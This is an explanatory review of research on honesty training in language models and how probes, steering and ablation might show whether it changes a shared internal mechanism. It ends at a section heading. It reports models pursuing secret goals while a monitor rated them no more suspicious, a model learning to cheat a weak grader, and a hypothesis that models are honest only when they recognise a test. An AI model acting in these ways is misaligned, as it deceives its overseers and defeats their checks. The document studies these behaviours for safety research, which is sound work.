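# Internal evidence that honesty training changed a shared mechanism in language models

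## Honesty training and how a model's internal states are read

Large language models are programs that generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using billions of numerical weights set during training. They sometimes state things that conflict with information they hold. A coding assistant may report running tests it never ran, and a chatbot may agree with a user's mistake that it would correct if asked neutrally. Honesty training is further training meant to make a model's statements match what the model represents as true. It often also changes the model's behavior on tests that look nothing like the training data. This could be because the training altered internal machinery shared by many kinds of honest and dishonest answers, or because it altered something narrower that happens to help on those tests as well.

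In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 high-school-level questions. The assistant answers the question correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant tells the truth in both. The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue a secret goal and keep it confidential. In one task, the model books flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, at far higher cost.

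When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective, while the fine-tuned version nearly always did. The F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The fine-tuned model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its secret goal, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. It still pursued the secret goals as successfully as before, and a monitoring model rated it no more suspicious.

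None of the training conversations were about secret goals, so something about admitting a mistake in biology or history carried over to admitting a covert plan. Li and colleagues did not examine the model's weights and activations to find out what carried over. They trained the model through OpenAI's interface, which does not expose these, and they list studying them as future work.

### Honesty, accuracy and how a test finds a belief

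A model can be honest but wrong. If everything it produces about Australia treats Sydney as the capital, the answer "Sydney" is an error but not a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction using the true answer T, the model's belief B and its statement S. A model is inaccurate when B differs from T. It lies when S differs from B and it intends the listener to accept S.

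Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the correlation with honesty may not hold for current ones. The result is still enough to rule out testing honesty with a quiz on facts, which developers had often done.

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. As a working definition, Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie. Their benchmark, MASK, applies this definition to 1,500 examples. One example, which *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reprints, casts the model as an Apple customer service representative with orders to protect the company's image. A customer asks whether outside investigators linked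 Apple to forced labour and demands a yes or a no. The model's reply is the pressured answer. Separately, the tester asks the model about the same fact three times without assigning it a role, and for yes-or-no facts adds two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. A second language model reads all the replies and records which answer each one commits to. MASK counts a lie if the pressured answer contradicts a consistent neutral answer. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, it records no belief and therefore no lie.

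A table in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six forms this pressure takes, including pressure to stand by an earlier falsehood, to invent statistics, and to continue a draft that already contains false claims. Ren and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. They also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just told the truth, and its answer matched the label in 83.6% of cases.

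That is decent support for the method, but the headline score is one minus the share of lies, and evasive replies don't count as lies. A model that learned only to dodge awkward questions would look more honest on MASK. The method also assumes that the neutral answer reflects what the model believes. If training taught a model to give the same false answer under all conditions, MASK would count that answer as a sincere error.

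A more recent benchmark, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), applies the same logic to customer service work with tools and records. The model must first show, on a neutral question, that it can use the policy and the customer's file to work out what the customer is owed. It then meets the customer, with a private business reason to deny the claim. The study separates lies under an incentive from lies under direct orders. With a distrustful customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases under the incentive and in 88% when told to lie. Li and colleagues tested secrecy under orders, so a model that stops keeping secrets in their tasks may have become more honest or merely less obedient. There is some sign that it became less obedient, since their fine-tuned model followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones 61% of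 the time, down from 72%.

### Ways of training for honesty

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Trainers collect conversations that end in an honest reply and adjust the model's weights to make that reply more likely. The customer service study used a variant called best-of-N, which samples several replies from the model and trains on the one that scores highest for honesty. The study tested a small number of open models and reports that, after training, they lied significantly less when they had an incentive to lie. Self-report fine-tuning, the method of Li and colleagues, is supervised fine-tuning on conversations in which the model comments truthfully on something it said earlier.

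Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common form of preference training, uses examples that each contain a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. It rewards the model for raising the preferred reply's probability, relative to its starting value, by more than the rejected reply's. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used DPO to train two small models, from the Mistral and Gemma families, against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user against what the model represents as true. The prompts were trivia questions in which a user voices an opinion, and the preferred reply disagreed with users who were wrong. As a control, called sham training, the study trained copies of the same models on the same prompts with the preferred and rejected labels shuffled at random. Sham training has the same size and form as the real training but doesn't teach honesty, so any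 change that appears in both runs comes from fine-tuning itself.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes confession training, which teaches a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer, on request, with a separate report on whether it obeyed each of its instructions. Training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report can lower the reward for the answer. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases on average. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader that the model could fool. The model learned to cheat in its answers, but it confessed to the cheating more reliably as training continued.

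The 4.4% is a level rather than a change, so it can't be compared with the increase in *Spilling the Beans*. OpenAI also found that nearly all the missed confessions occurred because the model was genuinely confused about whether it had complied. If so, better confessions may come as much from careful checking as from honesty.

### How far the gains reach

A held-out test has a subject, format or incentive that was absent from the honesty training. Li and colleagues' result drew attention because the hidden-goal tasks are held out in all three respects, but the result depends on seemingly minor details of the data.

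Their main method trains the model on both halves of each conversation, so GPT-4.1 learns both to give wrong answers half the time and to admit them. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already in the conversation, detection of hidden goals fell sharply on two of the four tasks and the model revealed no details on any. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, which makes the error look more like the model's own doing, restored part of the effect. Training on admissions alone probably worked less well because GPT-4.1 had almost nothing to learn from it. The model already judged its earlier answers correctly 99% of the time. Training it on wrong answers alone lowered that figure to 72%, close to halfway to guessing, so training on the honest replies then had something to correct.

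Another of their variations separates honesty from accuracy. Li and colleagues gathered hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong on ten tries out of ten, mostly with the same wrong answer. They trained one copy to judge its earlier answer by the truth, and another to judge it by what the model seemed to believe. The first copy lost most of the carry-over to hidden goals, while the second kept a good deal of it even though its training data were full of factual errors. This is probably the paper's best behavioural evidence that what carries over has to do with matching statements to beliefs.

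Chaurasia, Tan and Li, two of whom worked on the original, followed this up in spring 2026. To stop the method from teaching models to give wrong answers, they replaced the invented errors with mistakes GPT-4.1 made on its own. They kept the questions and format the same, so only the source of the errors differed. In one test, they told the model to argue for a given answer and conceal any mistake. After training on invented errors, the model confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than to right ones. After training on its own errors, the gap was 5 points, no better than the untrained model. The difference between the two kinds of training was even larger on the hidden-goal tasks.

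The version that generalised also became less accurate. It gave wrong answers to 48% of factual questions that the original model had got right, compared with 11% for the version trained on its own mistakes and 9% for GPT-4.1 itself (the write-up's summary puts this last figure near zero). The original recipe already had this problem, with an error rate of 43%.

The two papers appear to disagree because they define "on-policy" differently. Li and colleagues wrote that errors must be on-policy, meaning that the model has learned to produce them itself, wherever they came from. The replication found "off-policy" errors better, but it used "on-policy" for errors the untrained model already made. Both results fit the idea that the model must say something it represents as false and then admit it, so a mistake it sincerely believes would not qualify. Chaurasia and colleagues tested that idea and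 found little support for it, because mistakes the model rarely made and mistakes it made most of the time produced nearly the same weak carry-over. They used one model and mostly one random seed, so the question is still open.

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested honesty training on models pushed to lie by their prompts or by earlier training. Training on self-report data unrelated to the lies raised the average rate of honest answers across five held-out settings from 27% to 52%. Three of those settings used models explicitly trained to lie, and such models may not actually be lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* that a model trained to say the sky is green lies only if it still represents the sky as blue. It might instead have come to believe the new claim, or have learned to repeat it without any belief about it. They surveyed seven families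 of models built to be dishonest and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the hidden belief existed.

Models that developers have trained to censor avoid some of this artificiality. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese open-weight models. These often give false answers about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally give true ones, so they have the knowledge. The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on honest replies about unrelated subjects, such as truthful answers given despite an instruction to deceive. The training data contained none of the tested facts, but the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, went from uncovering 26% of them to 73% over ten attempts at each question.

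Here too, honesty training doesn't explain the whole gain, because fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat instructions, also made the answers more truthful, though by less. Africa and Pfau (2026), in *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, found a similar effect. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B to guess the gender of bloggers, with correct labels for some copies and wrong labels for others, and then asked the same 90 censorship questions. Government framing in the replies dropped by about 14 points in both cases. Many kinds of further training seem to disrupt censorship. Without a control run on data that doesn't teach honesty, a study of this kind can't show how much of its improvement came from the honesty in the data.

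These results provide almost no evidence about what changed inside the models. Chaurasia and colleagues used the same closed model as Li and colleagues and say they could not check their explanation against its internals. OpenAI's announcement reports only behaviour, and the Anthropic figure is a count of honest answers. Casademunt and colleagues had open weights and used internal methods, but they used them as alternatives to fine-tuning and to detect lies in the original models' answers, not to compare a model with its honesty-trained version. The anti-sycophancy study is the exception, since it checked whether an internal classifier still worked after DPO and after the sham run.

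### Activations, probes and directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, every token has a vector, often thousands of numbers long, called its activation, which the next layer takes as input. The activation holds what the model has computed so far about the token and its context, in a form that nobody designed and that people can't read by eye.

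A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read one property from activations. The usual kind computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation $a$ and converts it to a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Since $w$ has one entry for each number in the activation, it defines a direction in the space of possible activations. The further an activation lies along that direction, the closer the probe's output is to 1.

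Africa and Pfau selected 34 persuasive answers in which Qwen had named the wrong gender for a blogger. A probe on the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model began to reason, picked the right gender 74% of the time. So the activations carried information that the answers contradicted. But Africa and Pfau had trained the probe on the bloggers' real genders, and a good classifier can extract information that the model never uses, so the result does not establish that Qwen believed the right answer.

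Probes for honesty need examples that differ in honesty and, ideally, in nothing else. Casademunt and colleagues used 306 pairs in which the assistant says the same sentence, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user has asked for accurate information in one case and false information in the other. A probe can't separate the two cases using the assistant's words, but it may well be using the user's request. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early and influential study of this approach, reported above 90% accuracy at distinguishing new examples in which the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest. It also found a visible contrast between honest and dishonest replies when the model had an incentive to lie but no instructions to be honest or dishonest, where this concern is weaker. The probes of Casademunt and colleagues also transferred somewhat, catching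 false answers about as well as asking the model to grade the answer on the smaller censored model, but less well on the larger one.

One can also get a direction with no classifier at all, by subtracting averages. Take a set $H$ of honest examples and a set $D$ of dishonest ones, record the activation $a(x)$ for each example $x$ at the same layer, and compute

$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} a(x).$$

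The difference-in-means direction points from the average dishonest activation to the average honest one. Researchers call it a truth direction when the examples are true and false statements. When the examples are honest and deceptive answers, the reverse direction is a deception direction. The two directions may not lie along the same line, because a model can represent a statement as false without being about to use it to deceive anyone.

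Unlike probes and averages, which only observe, steering changes the model's activations while it runs. The experimenter adds a multiple of the direction, replacing $a$ with $a + \alpha v$, and sees how the output changes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three forms of steering with honesty vectors raised the share of honest MASK answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, with no change to the weights. The gains were largest on known facts and smaller on kinds of pressure less like the examples used to make the vectors, such as requests for statistics. Ren and colleagues had earlier trained models to imitate steering. They took the difference between activations under honest and dishonest prompts, added it to the model's normal activations to form a target, and adjusted the weights until the model produced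 something close to that target by itself. Honesty on MASK rose by 6.6 points in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and by 13.1 points in a 13-billion-parameter one. Telling the models to be honest raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively.

To ablate part of a model, the experimenter deletes a component or subtracts from each activation $a$ the part that lies along a direction $v$. The subtraction leaves $a - (a \cdot \hat v)\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. If a behaviour then disappears while others survive, it depended on what was removed. In some of the censored models that Casademunt and colleagues studied, other developers had already ablated the direction that accompanies refusals of harmful requests by erasing it from the weights.

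### What "shared mechanism" means

A shared mechanism here means one internal component or direction that a model uses across several kinds of honest and dishonest behaviour. In the opening case, the claim would be that the same direction or the same few components help determine both whether GPT-4.1 admits to a wrong answer in biology and whether it admits to favouring one airline. Training on the first kind of admission would have changed that shared part, or how later layers use it, and so changed the second. Removing the part should then disrupt both kinds of admission.

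A probe that works in many situations is some evidence of a shared mechanism, but not enough to establish one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a probe trained on several domains of truth and falsehood together did about as well in each as the best individual probe. Such a probe can succeed in every domain by adding up several unrelated directions, one for each domain in its training data, even though the model itself may never combine them. The paper also found that many probes presented as lie detectors fail when the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements.

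## What different explanations of an honesty gain predict inside the model

Suppose a model used to lie when a user or an instruction pushed it to. After honesty training, it tells the truth on the same prompts and on some held-out tests as well. At least four different changes inside the model could produce that result:

- A, a stronger signal: the model separates true from false more sharply than before, in a way that many situations share, and this signal now outweighs the pressure to lie.
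- B, rerouting: the truth signal is the same as before, but pressure no longer overrides it. (Routing is the later computation that decides whether an internal signal affects the answer.)
- C, a local patch: the model learned a correction that acts only on prompts like its training data.
- D, test recognition: the model is honest when it recognises that someone is testing it, and otherwise behaves as it did before.

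A stronger signal or a rerouting would give some reason to expect honesty in untested situations, while a local patch or test recognition would not. Good results on held-out tests count against a local patch, at least if the tests are unlike the training data, but not against test recognition, because the model could recognize those tests too.

### Earlier work on what fine-tuning changes

Researchers have found versions of the first three in studies unrelated to honesty. The clearest case of a strengthened mechanism comes from Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions puzzles such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", then asked what box F contains. Two of the versions had been fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet they solved 82% of the puzzles, compared with 66% for the original.

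In the original model, Prakash and colleagues traced the skill to 72 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model still got 66% right. With the same 72 heads, the two arithmetic models got 72% and 73% right, nearly 90% of their full accuracy, while random sets of heads scored about zero. Copying these heads' activations from a fine-tuned model into the original also improved the original's performance. So fine-tuning had mostly improved the existing mechanism, but it had also added to it, since the complete circuits in the arithmetic models had about 175 heads.

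The idea behind rerouting comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less abusive. Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation when the input triggers it. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors promote swear words and insults. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these vectors almost unchanged. Many tiny changes elsewhere had shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic neurons less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the triggering weights of just seven of these neurons by ten, the score rose to 0.458. By analogy, an honesty-trained model might keep the mechanisms for giving in to pressure but no longer trigger them.

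That account turned out to be incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, set the toxic neurons in four models to their post-DPO activity and left the other neurons alone. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, about half of which moved the activation away from toxicity and half towards it, with a modest net effect. If honesty training works the same way, no single component controls the rerouting, and an experimenter who removes a handful of components may see very little change.

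The local patch explanation is modelled on the "wrapper" described by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They fine-tuned small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. For example, they took a network built to count one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the network could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding a constant. This method fails on strings where the difference doesn't hold. Across their experiments, fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying ability. It usually added a small transformation on top, the wrapper, and pruning a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour.

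Honesty data can contain shortcuts of this kind. The anti-sycophancy training in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* paired every prompt in which the user is wrong with one in which the user is right, so a model couldn't do well by always disagreeing, which is the most obvious shortcut. But all the prompts used one template, in which the user states a belief and asks "Am I correct?" A model that became less sycophantic only in response to that wording would still have fit the data.

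The training method may matter too. DPO penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't. Lee and colleagues conjecture that this difference explains why the changes they found were spread thinly through the network, while the changes Jain and colleagues found were concentrated in late layers. If they are right, the same honesty data could produce something like rerouting under DPO and a local patch under ordinary fine-tuning.

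### A toy model

A toy model shows which measurements could tell the four explanations apart. Let the honest answer's score under pressure be

$$s = a\,t - b\,p,$$

where $t$ is the strength of the truth signal, $p$ is the pressure to lie, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights that later layers give to each. The model answers honestly if $s$ is above zero and lies if it is below. Before training, let $t = 1$, $p = 1$, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. The score is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the model lies.

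A stronger signal raises $t$ to 3, which gives $3 - 2 = +1$. Rerouting lowers $b$ to 0, which gives $1 - 0 = +1$. The local patch and test recognition don't change any of the four numbers. Each adds 2 to the score when its trigger is present, which gives $-1 + 2 = +1$, and the score otherwise stays at −1. All four changes produce the same behaviour where they act.

Now consider what a probe would find. Suppose that along the truth direction, activations average $t$ for statements the model represents as true and 0 for those it represents as false, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, with 0.5 being a guess. The difference between two such scores has mean $t$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

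$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $t = 1$ this is 0.76, and for $t = 3$ it is 0.98. The probe improves only if the signal grew stronger.

The truth direction, by contrast, looks the same whatever happened. If $u$ is a vector of length one along it, the difference-in-means direction is $u$ before training. Afterwards it is $3u$ if the signal grew stronger and $u$ otherwise. The usual comparison is the cosine,

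$$\cos(v_0, v_1) = \frac{v_0 \cdot v_1}{|v_0|\,|v_1|},$$

which ignores length, so it equals 1 in all four cases.

The remaining explanations predict different results only when someone intervenes on the model. The table gives the score each one predicts after removing one signal at a time. The predictions for a local patch assume prompts like its training data, and those for test recognition assume prompts that look like tests.

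| | Before training | A: stronger signal | B: rerouting | C: local patch | D: test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under pressure | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Cosine with the old truth direction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probe AUROC | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Score without the truth signal | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score without the pressure signal | +1 | +3 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
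| Score without the detector for training-like prompts | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Score without the test-recognition signal | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

When the pressure signal is removed, the trained model's score stays the same only in the rerouting case. Counting lies would miss this, because the trained model answers honestly at both +1 and +3. The experimenter has to measure how strongly the model favours the honest answer, or add pressure. With $p = 2$, the rerouted model still scores +1, while the other three fall to −1 and lie again.

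If an honesty gain comes from a local patch or from test recognition, removing the relevant detector should bring the lie back. The experimenter must first find that detector, which is much harder than removing it. Behaviour helps a little in distinguishing the two explanations. On a prompt that is plainly a test but has an unfamiliar format, a model with a local patch lies, while a model that recognises tests does not.

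The copying experiment of Prakash and colleagues is another way to detect a stronger signal. Copying the truth signal from the trained model into the original raises the original's score to $3 - 2 = +1$ if the signal grew, and leaves it at −1 otherwise.

Rerouting can also make later layers give more weight to the truth signal instead of less to the pressure. Raising $a$ to 3 also gives a score of $3 - 2 = +1$. No probe can detect this change, because $t$ hasn't changed. Steering can detect it, because adding one unit along the truth direction moves the score by $a$, which is 3 here and 1 in the original model.

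More than one explanation can also be true at once. If training raises $t$ to 2 and lowers $b$ to 1, the score is again +1 and the AUROC is 0.92. In real models, pressure may also weaken the truth signal itself instead of competing with it later in the computation. Large models often have backup pathways that take over when an experimenter removes one, so a null result from an ablation is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

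### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can use two kinds of probe to compare two checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights). They train a frozen probe on the first checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the second, but train a refitted probe afresh on each checkpoint. If both probes do as well after honesty training as before, the signal is still in the same place. If only the frozen probe gets worse, the signal is still present but has moved. If both improve, the signal probably grew stronger.

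Frozen probes get worse after many kinds of training. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and prompts the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUROC. Compressing the models without training them did this to only about 2%. Retrained probes recovered most of the loss, so the models usually still represented these distinctions, but in somewhat different directions.

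None of this fine-tuning was about honesty, so a frozen truth probe that fails after honesty training may show only that the model was trained. A frozen probe that keeps working is more informative, but it shows only that the signal it reads is still there. The probe for prompts the model should refuse was the most stable of Duan's four probes, even though one of the updates trained the models specifically on refusal and safety.

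The gap in accuracy between a frozen probe and a refitted one does not seem to be a reliable measure of how far the signal rotated. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code, using probes to detect which task the prompt had paired with which name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's from 0.864 to 0.792. They conclude that the old probe became less compatible with the new checkpoints, but they decline to divide the loss into rotation and lost information. That seems right, because a refitted probe can also fail for other reasons, such as too little training data, and can succeed by picking up something new that the old probe never used.

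Successful honesty training leaves few lies for refitting a deception probe. If a model lied in 40 of 100 test conversations before training and lies in 2 afterward, the new probe has only two lies to learn from. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* avoids this by labelling each prompt by whether the user is wrong, regardless of the model's answer. This keeps the two classes equal in size, but the probe then detects users' mistakes rather than the model's lies.

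The choice of score also matters, because AUROC depends only on ranking and so ignores a shift that affects every activation equally. If training moved all the activations in the toy model two units along the truth direction, the frozen probe's AUROC would stay at 0.76. But a cut-off set halfway between the old averages would now label about 93% of false statements as true, so accuracy would fall sharply.

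AUROC also has a ceiling of 1. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they had trained on. If the toy signal had started at 4 instead of 1, the AUROC would already have been 0.998, and a rise to 6 would have raised it by only about 0.002. The distance between the two averages, in units of noise, has no ceiling, so it is the better measure of a strong signal.

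### Comparing directions

As the toy model showed, a signal can triple in strength without changing the cosine. A low cosine is also easy to misread. Activations vary a lot along a few dimensions and hardly at all along most. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* puts the effective number of dimensions in its data at fewer than 100, out of 8,192. Two probes can classify everything alike and still have a low cosine, because they can differ greatly along the thousands of dimensions where activations barely vary, without affecting their output.

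The paper's remedy is the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the activations vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take two probes with weights $w_A = (1, 1)$ and $w_B = (1, -1)$. Their plain cosine is 0, because $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$, so they look unrelated. Now suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second. The numerator becomes $100 - 1 = 99$, each square root in the denominator is $\sqrt{101}$, and the result is $99/101 = 0.98$. Both probes are reading the first dimension, and the second hardly affects them.

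The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. That explains why it predicts so well whether a probe trained on one domain works in another ($R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine).

When the probes come from different checkpoints, the value can depend heavily on which checkpoint's covariance is used. If training reduced the variance along the first dimension from 100 to 4, the same pair of probes would score $3/5 = 0.6$, even though neither probe had changed. Also, a high value means only that the probes agree, and two probes that both respond to the length of the answer would agree very well.

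Unrelated directions in a model's activations can have a cosine well above zero, unlike random vectors with thousands of entries. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* compares a sycophancy direction with a direction for false statements and reports a cosine of 0.66 in Gemma-2-2B. When the study repeated the calculation 500 times with shuffled labels, which removes any real relationship, 5% of the cosines were 0.50 or higher. The reported 0.66 is therefore above chance, but by much less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

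### Transfer of steering and overlap of components

Instead of comparing two directions on paper, one can take the direction from the old checkpoint and see whether it still steers the new one. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ask models to label statements as true or false and measure the average value of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$. For false statements, call this $P^-$ before steering and $\tilde P^-$ after. The intervention effect is

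$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde P^- - P^-}{1 - P^-},$$

the share of the available distance that steering covered. A model that goes from −0.8 to +0.6 has moved 1.4 out of a possible 1.8, an effect of 0.78. If the old direction steers the new model as well as the new model's own direction does, later layers still respond to the old one.

A finding of no change is more convincing if the same method has found change elsewhere. Du and colleagues found such a change in the direction that governs refusals. The chat version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of harmful requests. Ablating its own refusal direction cut that to 1%. Ablating the refusal direction taken from the base model, the version before chat training, only cut it to 95%.

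Steering comparisons can also mislead. A difference-in-means direction gets longer when the signal gets stronger, so the direction computed after honesty training may have a bigger effect just because it is longer. The two directions should be scaled to the same length. The target of the steering can also change. When a small model gave a wrong answer, Ravulapalli and Chadha steered it towards whatever answer a probe read from its activations. This repaired 56 of 298 errors early in the model's training and 174 of 271 at the end. Better readings by the probe could account for much of this improvement, rather than the model becoming easier to steer, because steering towards the correct answer had already repaired 239 of the 298 early errors.

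Another kind of measure tests whether both checkpoints rely on the same components. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* ranks a model's $N$ attention heads by how much their contributions to the activation differ between two conditions, then counts the heads that appear in the top $\sqrt{N}$ of two such rankings. In a model with 1,024 heads, each list has 32 heads, and two random lists would share one head on average.

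Much of any overlap above chance is uninteresting, because some heads are active whatever the task. In Gemma-2-2B, unrelated tasks such as judging sentiment or topic overlapped with these rankings at four to seven times chance. Important heads also cluster in certain layers, so the study checked most of its models against a stricter baseline that shuffles heads only within each layer. High overlap is expected between two checkpoints of one model. After DPO on GPT-2, Lee and colleagues found a cosine above 0.99 between the old and new values of every set of weights, even though the model's behaviour had changed a great deal.

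Shared heads don't imply a shared direction, because one head can write along one direction for factual mistakes and another for matters of opinion. Different heads can also write along the same direction. Faithfulness is a more demanding measure. Prakash and colleagues define it as the accuracy of the old circuit running alone in the new model, divided by the accuracy of the whole new model. For one of their arithmetic models that was 0.72 divided by 0.82, or 0.88, so about an eighth of the performance came from outside the old circuit.

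All these comparisons require researchers to choose a direction or a set of components beforehand, so they miss changes anywhere else. Crosscoders, which learn a joint dictionary of features from both models, are one attempt to avoid this limitation.

### Noise floors

Suppose the truth directions of two checkpoints have a cosine of 0.8. Whether that indicates a change depends on how precisely the data determine each direction. Splitting the examples for one checkpoint into two halves, computing a direction from each and taking the cosine between them shows this. If that cosine is also 0.8, the comparison between checkpoints gives no evidence of a change.

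When the noise differs between checkpoints, a standard correction helps. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the split-half cosines of the two checkpoints. Then

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} \approx \frac{\cos_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_0\, r_1}}.$$

With $r_0 = 0.9$ and $r_1 = 0.8$, an observed cosine of 0.80 corresponds to a corrected cosine of about 0.94, so most of the apparent change was noise. The comparison between checkpoints should use half of the examples for the old model and the other half for the new one. If both models see the same examples, the quirks of those examples shift both estimated directions in the same way and make them look more alike than they are.

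Rankings of components need the same check. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, the importance of attention heads in Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.87 between two halves of the data, so a correlation of 0.87 between that model and a fine-tuned version would not indicate a change. Comparing halves of the data measures only the noise from the choice of examples. Training the same model again with a different random seed could also give a different direction, and measuring that variation requires several training runs.

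### Sham training

A change well above the noise may still come from fine-tuning itself, so the anti-sycophancy study included sham runs with shuffled labels. The effect specific to honesty training is the change after that training minus the change after the sham runs.

The weakness of sham training as a control is that its random labels contradict each other. One example pushes the model towards agreeing with the user and the next pushes it away, so the updates partly cancel and the model may barely move. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, sham training changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.002. Duan also used small LoRA updates of the same rank, but on coherent data, and found a median AUROC loss of about 0.037. The probes and tasks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that training on random labels may understate how much ordinary training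 affects a probe. A tougher control would train the model on something consistent but unrelated, such as a formatting style, until the weights had moved as far as in the honesty run.

Sham runs of this kind don't separate honesty from other traits that honest replies share. If the preferred replies disagree with users more often, or are longer, the model also learns to disagree more or write longer replies.

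### Which layer to read

Researchers studying a model with several dozen layers have several dozen chances to find a change. If they choose the layer where the difference looks largest, they will exaggerate the result. They can also easily find no difference by choosing a layer where a probe hardly works. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their earlier analyses because they had chosen the best layer by its accuracy on the test data.

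The layer a probe reads also affects which explanation the data seem to favour. Activations close to the output contain the answer the model is about to give. Rerouting changes that answer, so a probe there will register a change that looks like a stronger truth signal. A probe can distinguish rerouting from a stronger truth signal only if it reads a layer before pressure and truth combine. Nobody knows in advance which layer that is, so it is safest to report results for every layer.

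*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* shows how much the choice of layer can matter. Its main test of whether a sycophancy probe also detects false statements used a layer fixed in advance at 85% of the model's depth. In Gemma-2-2B, that is layer 22 of 26, where the AUROC was 0.83. But the paper's comparison before and after honesty training used layer 14 of the same model, where the AUROC was only 0.674 before training, so stability at layer 14 is weak evidence of stability at layer 22.

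### Why "no significant change" is not enough

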